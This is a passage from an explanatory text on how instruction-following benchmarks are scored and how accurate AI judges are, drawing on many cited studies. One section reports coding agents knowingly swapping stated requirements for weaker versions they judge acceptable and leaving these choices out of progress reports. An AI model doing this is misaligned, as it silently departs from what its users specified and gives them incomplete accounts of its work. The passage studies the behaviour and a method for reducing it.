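On the tasks checked mainly by AI judges, models met 90.6% of the checklist items, and the average task had 6.8 items. If each item were an independent event with a 90.6% chance of success, a model would complete a task of that length with this probability:

0.906^6.8 ≈ 0.51

The 14 models actually completed 64.5% of tasks on average, about 13 points more. Failures seem to cluster, so a response that misses one item is more likely than usual to miss another, and more responses have no failures.

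The gap is larger for long checklists. On the 24 tasks with 15 to 20 items, models met about 84% of items. If failures were independent, they would have met every item on roughly 6% of these tasks, but they did so on 28.3%. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison for the tasks checked by programs and found that every model did better than independence would predict, by an average of 3.0 points with two constraints and 6.0 points with three.

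The models completed more tasks than they would have if their failures had been spread at random, so this result doesn't support the idea that models are especially bad at combining constraints.

However, averages give only limited evidence about the cause. Part of the 13-point gap comes from using a single average length, because short tasks are much easier to complete than long ones. Repeating the calculation for five groups of tasks by length, still with 90.6% for every item, raises the prediction from 51% to about 53%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. For the tasks checked by programs, Xu and colleagues' explanation is that some tasks make all their constraints hard to satisfy. On the checklists, a single mistake could also make related items fail together. The judge could contribute too, since it graded all of a task's judged items together and a lenient reading of one could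 carry over to the next.

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models with up to 20 constraints at a time and found that some instructions helped each other while others conflicted. Averages can't separate these effects. Separating them would require the verdict on every constraint in every task, which benchmark designers could publish along with their totals.

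How failures cluster also matters to users. Suppose two systems each answer ten requests with ten constraints apiece, and each meets 90 of the 100 constraints. One misses a single constraint on every request, so it completes none of them. The other misses all ten constraints on one request and completes the other nine. Both average 90%, but someone who needs finished work would much prefer the second system.

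### The case for strictness

People often need an output to meet every constraint before they can use it. A recall notice that meets five of six constraints may be unusable, and a program that reads structured data may reject a file with one missing field. For uses like these, the all-or-nothing rate measures how often someone can use the output as it is, which an average doesn't measure.

The all-or-nothing rule is also harder to distort through the choice of questions. The earlier checklist for the recall notice split the deadline constraint into two questions: whether there was a deadline and whether it was 14 May. This changes Response A's flat average from 4/6 to 4/7 and Response B's from 5/6 to 6/7, so the gap between them widens from 0.17 to 0.29 even though the notices are the same. The all-or-nothing score stays at zero for both, because splitting a requirement or asking about it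 twice doesn't affect whether a response meets all of it. Adding a new requirement, however, will usually lower the all-or-nothing rate.

Strict scores can also separate strong systems more clearly. On CFBench's harder requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 79.9% of constraints on average and an early 2024 version of GPT-4 met 76.3%, a gap of 3.6 points. Claude met every constraint on 40.8% of the requests and GPT-4 on 31.0%, a gap of 9.8 points.

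### The case for partial credit

The all-or-nothing rule discards a lot of information because it gives a notice that is two words too long the same zero as a blank page. On hard benchmarks, it can fail to distinguish between systems at all. Among 1,168 tasks that most of their models had answered, Xu and colleagues found 421 that none of the 14 models had completed. Every model got zero on those tasks, even if some had met two of three constraints.

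Partial credit also makes sense when someone will finish the work. Gandhi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on their PowerPoint tasks, having it either operate PowerPoint with a mouse and keyboard or edit the files through code. On the 30 hard tasks, the mouse-and-keyboard version completed more, 35% against 30%, but the code version had the higher average score, 0.61 against 0.48. Someone who expects to make corrections anyway might therefore choose the code version, even if they would choose the other when they need finished slides.

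A partial score is useful only if its intermediate values mean something, and those are the hardest to get right. To test their scores, Gandhi and colleagues had people create slides with four intended degrees of success. The rank correlation between the scores and the intended degrees was 0.77. The scores were right for all the attempts with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones, but only 44% of the attempts with "some progress" and 62% of those with "significant progress" scored in the intended range. Many of the errors were scores on the wrong side of 0.5, the boundary between the two middle groups.

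The main danger of an average that rewards progress is compensation. Neat bullets can make up for a wrong deadline, and a system trained on that average may learn to make this trade. PPT-EVAL's formula prevents minor successes from making up for a critical failure, but it still lets success on one critical item offset failure on another. Response B gets 0.50 because it leaves out the supplier.

### Choosing a rule for a given use

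The best evidence for a rule would be what people do with the outputs. The manager could take 30 draft notices with different faults and decide whether to send, correct or restart each one. The rule that best predicted those decisions would be the right one for that shop. CFBench's threshold of 0.8 rests on roughly this kind of evidence, but the feedback was on general requests in Chinese, so the threshold may not suit recall notices. If the manager always reads notices before sending them, the time needed to fix a fault should count for more than the number of faults. If the system sends notices automatically, the deadline should be critical, and the consequences of sending a faulty notice should determine which other constraints are critical.

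Anyone comparing models can first check whether the scoring rule changes the ranking. DeepSeek-R1 came first on CFBench by the per-request average, the all-or-nothing rate and the priority rule, so someone choosing the top model from that list doesn't need to decide which rule is best. The rule can change the order lower down. On the harder requests, GPT-4 Turbo met every constraint more often than Qwen2-72B (37.0% against 34.2%), but Qwen2-72B did better under the priority rule (53.0% against 51.8%). A larger share of Qwen2-72B's failures must have been on secondary constraints. But these gaps are small enough that another sample of 500 requests could reverse either result.

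## Whether a score should treat omissions and substitutions alike

Most scoring rules give a failed constraint zero, whether the output ignored it or answered it wrongly. Under a flat average, the recall notice with the wrong date (Response B) therefore scores higher than the one with no date, because it still gets a point for putting 15 May in bold. People would disagree about whether B is the better notice.

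Giving every failure a zero makes sense when no failure is more useful or more harmful than another. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tested GPT-4o mini with rules such as "replace every 'lake' with 'stone'" in a meaningless string of words. The scoring program distinguishes a wrong word in an intact line, a line with a word missing or added, and a text whose structure has collapsed, but it gives all three zero. Nobody will act on the text, and writing "fish" is no closer to the required "stone" than leaving "lake" unchanged. People will act on the recall notice, however, and some errors in it are closer to correct than others.

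### Why a wrong answer might be worse

A substitution can look as if it satisfies the constraint. A manager who skims Response A for the bold date will see that it's missing. Response B has a bold date in the right place and the right month, so the manager has to remember the exact day to notice the error, and customers can't check the date at all.

A missing date may do more harm than a wrong one if the notice goes out. Response B's wrong date will make only those customers who come on 15 May late, whereas customers who see no deadline may come in June. Leaving aside the time it takes to fix a fault, its severity is the chance that nobody notices it multiplied by the harm it then does. If the manager is five times as likely to overlook a wrong date as a missing one, the wrong date is worse unless the missing one would do at least five times as much harm.

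Some checkers are worse at noticing omissions than at judging content that is present. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges on clinical notes, using a measure where 0.5 is chance. One judge scored 0.89 on content that was present but only 0.518 on omissions. The judge had been instructed that omissions were not errors, but deleting that instruction didn't help. Telling it to report omissions raised its score only to 0.556.

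An omission is harder for a judge to notice than a wrong statement, because it leaves nothing to compare with the record. A manager who asked for a deadline knows to look for one, and a judge with a checklist likewise knows what to look for.

### Why a wrong answer might be better

A substitution may deserve a higher score than an omission. If a user asks for a blue logo, a navy one may be usable and a colourless one may not. A substitution can also be easier to fix, since changing the colour of a sofa in a picture usually takes less work than adding a sofa. *Think, Plan, Paint* uses a four-step scale consistent with this view, which ranks an object of the wrong colour above a missing object.

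Credit for closeness works best when an output becomes less useful gradually, as a notice does when it runs a few words over the limit. With dates, errors of the same size can have different effects. If the deadline is 14 May, writing "13 May" gives customers one day less, but writing "15 May" makes some of them miss it. A larger error could mislead more customers, as "14 June" might, or be so obvious that it misleads nobody, as "14 May 1926" would. The best argument for partial credit is therefore that the output still does most of its job, which an evaluator can't judge from distance alone.

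### Long lists of instructions

Jaroslawicz and colleagues counted omissions and modifications separately in IFScale, their 2025 test of business reports with prescribed words. The lists ran from 10 to 500 words in steps of 10, with five random selections at each length. At 500 words, the best of the 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9%. Omissions made up a growing share of the failures as the lists got longer:

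| Model | Words included, of 500 | Omissions per modification, 100 words | Omissions per modification, 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.9% | 2.00 | 6.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.7% | 4.16 | 6.05 |
| Claude Opus 4 (reasoning) | 52.1% | 2.10 | 4.09 |
| o4-mini (medium) | 34.4% | 0.33 | 6.85 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.02 | 14.29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% | 23.97 | 34.88 |

When required to include 100 words, o4-mini used a variant of a required word three times as often as it left one out. When required to include 500, it left out nearly seven words for every variant it used.

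Scoring modifications differently from omissions could change the order of models with similar scores. Claude Opus 4 failed on about 240 of the 500 words, and its ratio implies that about 47 of these were modifications. Half credit for each would raise its score from 52.1% to about 56.8%, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would rise from 52.7% to about 56.1%. Deducting half a point for each would widen Sonnet's lead. Both adjustments are smaller than the typical variation between runs, so neither would show which model is better.

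These modifications are also mild. A report that uses "strategic" instead of "strategy" doesn't mislead anyone, so IFScale doesn't show whether models given too many instructions also make more factual errors.

Newer tests don't settle this. When Arize repeated the experiment in May 2026, the limit for leading models had risen to around 2,000 words, but the published results don't separate omissions from modifications. Kutomanov's test records the type of failure but covers only GPT-4o mini, which could follow about 37 or 38 replacement rules with 95% accuracy.

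### Specification satisficing in code

A substitution can also be deliberate. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider an option that meets a requirement, then choose one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. Wang and Zhang call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good-enough option.

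The main example involves cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into structured objects. The task was to let it keep the fields that converted and record those that failed. A method called "refine" then had to repair the failed fields with new data while preserving the others. Suppose a customer's name converted but the phone number didn't. If the new data contained a phone number and a different name, "refine" should change only the phone number.

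The agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered doing that. But it wanted to keep the original error for any field the new data didn't repair, although the task didn't ask for this. It decided to merge the new data with the whole original input, which meant the new name could overwrite the good one. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests, and the benchmark counted the task as failed.

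Averaged over the tests, this code would score 97%. If the agent had left out "refine", the first programmer to call it would have got an error message. The substitute often works, but when it doesn't, it can silently overwrite good data, which supports treating substitutions as worse than omissions.

To find out how common such choices are, Wang and Zhang interrupted agents before they wrote any code. They asked where each agent had concluded that it could handle a requirement differently from what the task stated. The answers described specification satisficing in 61 of 113 tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and in 105 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents gave four types of reason, sometimes several in one task:

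| Reason | What the agent concludes | Reports, GPT-5.6-Luna | Reports, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Some cases it covers will not arise | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | Another requirement justifies weakening it | 13 | 23 |

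Narrowing the scope is closer to an omission, because the code does not handle some cases that the requirement covers. The counts are also based on what agents reported, including some choices they had not yet settled, and many of the reports did not lead to failure. On its own, GPT-5.6-Luna passed 47.1% of the attempts at the 61 tasks.

The wording of the question helped reduce the problem. It described the agent as an adviser to the people who maintained the task description, so the agent could report a choice without treating it as a mistake. Wang and Zhang then told the agent that the description would not change and asked it to check each reported choice against the description. This raised GPT-5.6-Luna's average pass rate over four runs from 44.25% to 50.22%. Three existing self-review methods gained at most 1.99 points. In a single-run comparison, the full method passed 49.6% of tasks.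 Without the adviser role, it passed 43.4%, the same as the unaided agent.

In the cattrs task, the agent went back to changing only the failed fields and passed all 69 tests. But the overall pass rates don't show how many unfaithful choices remained in the code, since a task can fail for other reasons.

### Missing objects and misplaced attributes

A picture can omit a requested object, or it can show the object with an attribute that belongs to something else. Abdoli and colleagues code these failures separately. Across their 48 prompts, Ideogram 3.0 failed to meet 24 requirements because it left something out, while FLUX.2 failed to meet four for that reason. Attributes on the wrong object were not among the most common failures for any of the four systems.

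In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) divide image failures into 27 categories, including separate ones for colours, shapes and textures on the wrong object. This detail is useful because Flux, the best of the older generators they tested, succeeded on 93% of the colour prompts but only 43% of the texture prompts.

FineGRAIN has no category for a missing object. One of its colour prompts asks for a red sheep driving a white car. If the picture had no car, an annotator could record that only as a colour failure, even though nothing in the picture would be the wrong colour. Each image also gets a 1 or a 0 for the category its prompt is meant to test, so a sign with a few wrong words gets the same label as a blank one.

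Substitutions can differ a lot. One prompt from Abdoli and colleagues is for a stone monument engraved with a name, dates and a quotation. Hunyuan 3.0 produced unreadable marks, FLUX.2 engraved the correct name and dates in the wrong place, and Ideogram 3.0 replaced the dates with an unrelated number. The unreadable marks are obvious, but someone who doesn't know the dates could easily accept the wrong number.

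Abdoli and colleagues' scoring rule can penalize a substitution more than an omission. Asked for a picture of four swimmers on blocks numbered 5 to 8, Hunyuan 3.0 garbled the numbers. The picture missed the 10 points for correct numbering, lost another 4 for illegible text, and scored 13.7 out of 100. With blank blocks and no other garbled text, it would have scored 21.6. Penalizing the garbled numbers twice seems to conflict with the paper's aim of never scoring a single fact twice.

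### A scale that subtracts points for errors

A scale from October 2026 makes the difference explicit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. The criteria covered clinical decisions, the use of evidence and the patient's current state, and an AI judge gave one of four verdicts on each:

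| Verdict | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The response satisfies the criterion | 1 |
| Partial, where allowed | Correct but incomplete, with no relevant error | 0.5 |
| Omission | The response does not substantively address the criterion | 0 |
| Error | The response conflicts with the evidence or the criterion | −0.5 |

The score is the average of these values, or zero if the average is negative. Incomplete answers can earn partial credit, but near misses can't. On the recall notice, "Return the kettle in May" might earn 0.5 for the deadline because it only omits the day, while "15 May" gets −0.5 because it gives the wrong date.

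Response A still scores 4/6, because both of its failures are omissions. Response B drops from 5/6 to (5 − 0.5)/6, or to (4 − 0.5)/6 if the dependency rule also takes away its point for bold type:

| Scoring rule | Response A (no date) | Response B (15 May, in bold) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for both kinds of failure | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Zero for both, with the dependency | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 for an error | 0.67 | 0.75 |
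| −0.5 for an error, with the dependency | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The wrong date ranks below the missing one only when both rules apply. Under the dependency, B gets no point for its bold type, so any penalty is enough to rank it lower. The penalty would otherwise have to exceed a full point.

The main text of the paper doesn't explain why an error costs half a point, but the figure has consequences. If a system has a probability p of guessing an answer correctly, the expected value of guessing is:

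p − 0.5 × (1 − p)

The expected score from guessing is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than one third. If errors and omissions both score zero, an uncertain system never loses by guessing. A penalty of one point would raise the threshold to one half. An evaluator could therefore set the penalty by deciding how sure a system should be before it gives a date. But the penalty stops working for very poor responses, because a response that gets everything wrong scores zero, the same as a blank page.

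The penalty can also change comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 omitted 7.1% of the criteria and got 7.4% wrong, while Gemini 3.1 omitted 11.7% and got 4.1% wrong. Claude failed fewer criteria in total, 14.5% against 15.8%. But an error scores 1.5 points below a correct answer and an omission only 1 point below, so Claude loses about 18.2 points per hundred criteria and Gemini about 17.9. That estimate ignores partial credit and the floor at zero, either of which could reverse such a small difference.

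Evaluators have a good reason to count omissions and substitutions separately, even if they weight them equally. When recommending initial tests, models omitted 33.4% of the required decisions and got only 0.3% wrong. When staging the cancer, they omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that reducing the omissions requires better coverage of the task, while reducing the errors requires better interpretation of evidence.

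A more detailed prompt can reduce omissions, but it can also introduce false claims. When the researchers listed in the prompt everything a response should cover, the average quality of decisions rose for 28 of the 30 models, but faithfulness to the patient's record fell for 28 of them. In one case, the longer response added a missing assessment of the patient's sore mouth but also said the patient had an inflamed oesophagus, which nobody had confirmed.

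### When the AI discloses the change

Someone is more likely to notice a fault if the AI points it out. If the AI had added "I couldn't confirm the deadline, so I used 15 May" to Response B, the manager could have corrected the date in seconds. Without that message, the notice might go out with the wrong date.

None of the scoring rules described so far gives credit for a message that the output is incomplete when the system can satisfy the request in full. In Arize's test, GPT-5.5's output sometimes stopped partway, with an explanation that it could not produce the full report with 4,000 required terms. Arize still counted these responses as failures, which is right for a test of how many words a model can include. It also found the incomplete reports frustrating because someone had to read the whole output to discover that the model had stopped early. A warning at the top would have been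 more useful.

Researchers can measure disclosure separately. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares what agents did with what their progress reports reveal, using the same probes for different kinds of report. For facts that a reader couldn't infer, average scores for five kinds of report ranged from 0.017 to 0.602. The longest reports, with a median of about 8,500 characters, scored lowest, so asking for longer reports isn't enough to get disclosure.

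An agent also has to recognise that it has something to disclose. According to Wang and Zhang, an agent that has accepted its own reading of a requirement sees nothing to report. A score that relied on voluntary admissions would miss substitutions made this way.

A score could account for disclosure by cancelling the penalty for a disclosed error without awarding any points. A disclosed wrong date would then get 0 instead of −0.5, and with the dependency rule Response B would score 0.67, the same as Response A. Meeting the constraint would still score higher than admitting a failure. The disclosure would have to identify the constraint and what had changed, since a system could otherwise attach "please check all details" to everything. It would also have to be separate from the notice, because customers shouldn't receive a recall notice with a warning that its deadline may be wrong.

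## How accurate verdicts on single constraints are

All of these scoring rules assume that the verdicts are correct. If a judge misses the wrong date in Response B, the notice gets full marks under every rule. Decomposed verification is especially vulnerable to such mistakes because its whole score comes from a judge's verdicts. Researchers test judges by comparing their verdicts with gold labels, which usually come from people who checked the same constraints.

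### Measuring a judge

Suppose people check 100 constraints on a batch of recall notices and find that 85 are met and 15 are not. Judge X says "yes" to everything. Judge Y passes 75 of the 85 met constraints and rejects 9 of the 15 failed ones. Four common measures give these results:

| Measure | What it measures | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that match the gold labels | 0.85 | 0.84 |
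| Balanced accuracy | Average of the accuracy on met constraints and the accuracy on failed ones | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Macro-F1 | Average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | 0 | 0.43 |

Judge X has the higher accuracy but is useless because it never finds a fault, as the other measures show. Judge Y correctly judges 88% of the met constraints and 60% of the failed ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.74.

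An F1 score covers one label at a time. It goes down when the judge uses the label wrongly and when the judge fails to use it where it belongs:

F1 = 2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

Judge Y gives 9 correct "no" verdicts and 10 wrong ones, and it misses 6 failures, so its F1 for "no" is 18/34, or 0.53. Its F1 for "yes" is 0.90, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

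Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judge Y's verdict is "yes" 81% of the time, and 85% of the gold labels are "yes". Two unrelated sets of verdicts with those rates would match 72% of the time. Judge Y matches the gold labels 84% of the time, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or 0.43.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge that will compare models. This measure depends only on how often the judge is right about met constraints and about unmet ones, while the other three also depend on the share of constraints in the test that are met. If 95 of the 100 constraints had been met and Judge Y had erred at the same rates, its balanced accuracy would still be 0.74, but its kappa would drop to 0.26. Kappa values from different tests are therefore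 hard to compare.

In one example from Collot and colleagues, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and the second catches 57%, but the first also raises more false alarms. The second judge scores higher on accuracy and macro-F1, while the first scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues call the first judge the right choice, which is true for their purpose. Someone who has to read every flagged response might disagree, since the first judge finds 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms.

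### When most constraints are met

Real tests are about as lopsided as the example. MCJudgeBench (Lee et al., May 2026) uses 141 instructions with 653 constraints from INFOBENCH and ComplexBench. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the responses, because a stronger one would have produced too few failures. People labelled 555 of the constraints "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial". Three annotators independently labelled the constraints in a tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88.

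A judge that always output "yes" would have an accuracy of 0.850. The table compares this baseline with the real judges. The last column gives the share of constraints on which a judge's verdict changed at least once in five runs.

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | – | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% |
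| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 0.836 | 0.569 | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 0.821 | 0.607 | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 0.775 | 0.592 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% |
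| Llama 3.2 3B | – | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% |

Only three of the 11 real set-ups are more accurate than answering "yes" to everything, and the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is ahead by about five verdicts out of 653. All 11 score higher than that baseline on macro-F1, so they do find faults. They lose accuracy because they also reject constraints that people accepted, or choose the wrong one of the three labels. Ranking these judges by accuracy would be a mistake, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning comes second on accuracy but second to last on macro-F1.

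The judges did worst on partial cases, which most judges labelled "yes" more often than "partial". If only complete satisfaction counts as a pass, each of these errors raises the score. Response B's bolding of the wrong date is the kind of near miss that could pass this way. However, a third of macro-F1 depends on just 33 partial cases, so small differences between judges on that measure mean little.

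Lee and colleagues tested four judges both with and without reasoning, which lets a model work through the problem before answering. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four, but made only Claude Sonnet 4.6 more consistent across repeated runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict nearly five times as often with reasoning as without it. Consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent.

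The researchers also reworded the judge's instructions, for example by listing the constraints in a different order, and separately reworded the responses without changing which constraints they met. Rewording the instructions changed between 2.9% and 10.5% of verdicts, and rewording the responses changed between 3.6% and 7.5%. Most figures in the last column of the table are larger, but that column counts any change across five runs, so comparing the runs two at a time is fairer. By that measure, when the four commercial models judged without reasoning, rewording the instructions changed more verdicts than rerunning the judge. GPT-5.2, for instance, changed 4.5% of its verdicts between runs and 9.0% after the rewording. For the two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, rerunning changed more verdicts. Llama changed 18.1% between runs and 10.5% after the rewording.

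Rewording usually made right verdicts wrong about as often as it made wrong ones right, so it adds more noise than bias. That noise matters little over hundreds of verdicts, but it matters more to the shop manager, whose notice may pass or fail because of the order in which the judge read the constraints.

### The cases on which judges disagree

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, concentrated on difficult verdicts. They began with 20,685 criteria that people had written or checked for existing benchmarks, along with responses from nine open models. They then selected cases as follows:

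1. Four AI judges graded every response against its full checklist. The researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges looked at each remaining criterion separately and explained their verdicts. If they now agreed, the case went into an easy set with their shared verdict as its label.
3. If they still disagreed, two more AI models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the explanations and decided. If those two agreed, the case went into a hard set. If not, the researchers discarded it.

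This left 3,486 cases, 2,034 easy and 1,452 hard, or about one in six of the original criteria. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing would score 50%:

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
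| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |

GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, did only slightly better than guessing on the hard set. That set excludes criteria on which judges readily agree, so the error rate of nearly half may not hold in ordinary use. But disputed cases can still affect a benchmark's results. When three judges graded one small model's responses to CFBench, marking each whole checklist at once without explanations, GPT-5.1 gave the model 55% and GPT-4o gave it 80%.

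How Pan and colleagues built the hard set also affects the ranking of the judges. Cases entered the set because four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, disagreed on them, so at least one of the four was wrong on each case. o3 helped set the labels, so its score partly measures agreement with itself. On a separate set of disputed cases that people had labelled, o3 was right 79.9% of the time.

The benchmark's labels are imperfect. Two people checked a random sample of 160 labels and agreed with 85.0% of them (kappa 0.70). A judge that matched people perfectly might therefore score only about 85% on the benchmark, and probably less on the hard set. So we can't tell which of two judges is better from scores of 83% and 85%.

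Pan and colleagues also sorted the criteria into 13 kinds. Averaging the results for the four judges tested on both sets, the weakest kinds were:

- completing a specified task, such as replacing every instance of a phrase (74.7%)
- keeping to a role or persona (75.6%)
- general requirements about quality (76.4%)
- staying within a topic (76.9%)

The paper also lists format structure as a common weakness, but it compares each kind of criterion only with others in the same group. The judges averaged 78.4% on format, close to their overall average of 79.1%. GPT-4o did worst on order, getting 61.3% of those criteria right, while gpt-oss-120b got 94.7% right. A program could check many requirements of this sort, which is a good reason not to give them to an AI judge.

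Judges did comparatively well on tone, at 81.1%, but this offers the shop manager only limited reassurance, because the figure covers only criteria on which judges had initially disagreed, and AI models set the labels. *IF-RewardBench*, which has human labels for everything a program can't check, found nearly the opposite. Its judges were better at checking numbers and format than at checking style or whether a response suited a particular situation.

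### Verdicts on images

Ban and colleagues tested their judges on 100 prompts from real users. An older generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, made one picture for each prompt, and a person answered 1,810 questions about the pictures. The answers were 1,268 "yes", 505 "no" and 37 "irrelevant". Gemini 3 Flash was right on 93.0% of the questions and Qwen3.5-27B on 91.9%, while answering "yes" every time would be right on 70%.

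A third judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, was only about five points less accurate, but nearly all its errors were accepting requirements that the pictures failed. It correctly accepted 99% of the requirements that the pictures met but rejected only 49% of those they failed, while the other two judges rejected between 81% and 85% of the failures. On the portrait of Vishnu described earlier, it accepted that the god held certain objects, though neither the person nor the stronger judges found them in the correct hands.

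The 93.0% figure may not hold for the benchmark. Its prompts are about four times as long as typical ones, and the generators are much better, so the remaining faults are likely to be smaller and harder to spot. An AI judge tested only on older pictures can become outdated, as GenEval's object detector did. Only one person supplied the labels, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

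Even if 93.0% of answers are correct, a picture with 30 questions would get about two wrong answers on average. These errors may not matter much in an average over 310 pictures, but a developer who wants to know what is wrong with one picture can't tell which answers to ignore.

### Ranking responses to one request

Some uses require comparing several responses to the same request, such as when a company generates eight and sends the best one. *IF-RewardBench* tests whether judges can rank such a group. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses, about seven per instruction. All the responses to an instruction come from the same model, so that differences in writing style are less likely to influence the judge.

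People decided whether each response met each constraint. The benchmark ranks one response above another only if the first does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. It leaves out pairs in which each response meets a constraint that the other fails, so nobody has to decide which constraint matters more. Annotators then removed unclear comparisons, such as those between two failures of different severity, and kept 71.2% of the comparisons.

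The judge checks the constraints, and the share it marks as met becomes the response's score. The last column compares the resulting order with the human one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Judge | F1 on met constraints | F1 on violated constraints | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
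| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |

The four larger AI judges were almost equally good at recognising met constraints. They differed mainly in how well they found violations, and the judges that found more violations also ranked the responses better. Judges had more trouble when instructions had many constraints or when responses came from stronger models. As AI systems improve, they fail less often and their responses become harder to judge, so a judge's accuracy on older responses may overstate its accuracy on newer ones.

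People did not reach a correlation of 1 either. When annotators first labelled the constraints, their agreement (kappa) was 0.67, and it reached 0.87 only in a later round of checking. Some constraints may have no single correct verdict, and a better judge won't help with those, though clearer wording might.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps a little. Five votes raised GLM-4.6's correlation from 0.422 to 0.484, but Qwen3-32B's barely improved, from 0.285 to 0.296. Neither improved further with more than seven votes. Voting removes errors that vary from run to run, but it doesn't help when a judge misreads a constraint the same way every time.

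A panel of different models avoids some shared mistakes, but it can't fully make up for weak members. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) compared a panel of five large models with a panel of five small ones. The two panels agreed on 75.9% to 89.6% of criteria, depending on whose work they were grading. The small models split three to two on about 30% of criteria, and the large ones on about 9%. The comparison has no human labels, so it shows that the choice of panel changes verdicts but not which panel was right. Most of the paper's authors work for PortexAI, which developed the grading system.

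### Why rankings of models survive

Rankings of whole models are much more stable, as Xu and colleagues found when three judges graded the same responses from 14 models. These are the shares of tasks on which each judge accepted every item, for five of the models and for all 14:

| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | GPT-OSS 120B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
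| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.4% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% |
| Average of all 14 | 68.1% | 61.2% | 64.3% |

A model's highest and lowest scores from different judges were 7.1 points apart on average, but the correlation between any two judges' rankings was at least 0.97. On the items that needed an AI judge, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 92.7% to 94.5% of the time. Each judge passed about 90% of items, so two judges would have agreed on roughly 85% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64.

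Part of the explanation is that each ranking rests on nearly 8,000 judged items per model. If a judge errs at random, most of the errors cancel out over that many verdicts. Leniency doesn't cancel out, but it raises every model's score and so tends to leave the order alone. Collot and colleagues express this in a formula. If a model truly meets a share *x* of its constraints, and the judge passes a share *s* of the met constraints and a share *f* of the failed ones, the measured rate is:

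measured rate = s × x + f × (1 − x)

The measured difference between two models is then the true difference multiplied by (*s* − *f*). For Judge Y, *s* is 0.88 and *f* is 0.40. Two models that truly meet 90% and 80% of constraints would score 83.4% and 78.6%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4.8, but the better model still comes first.

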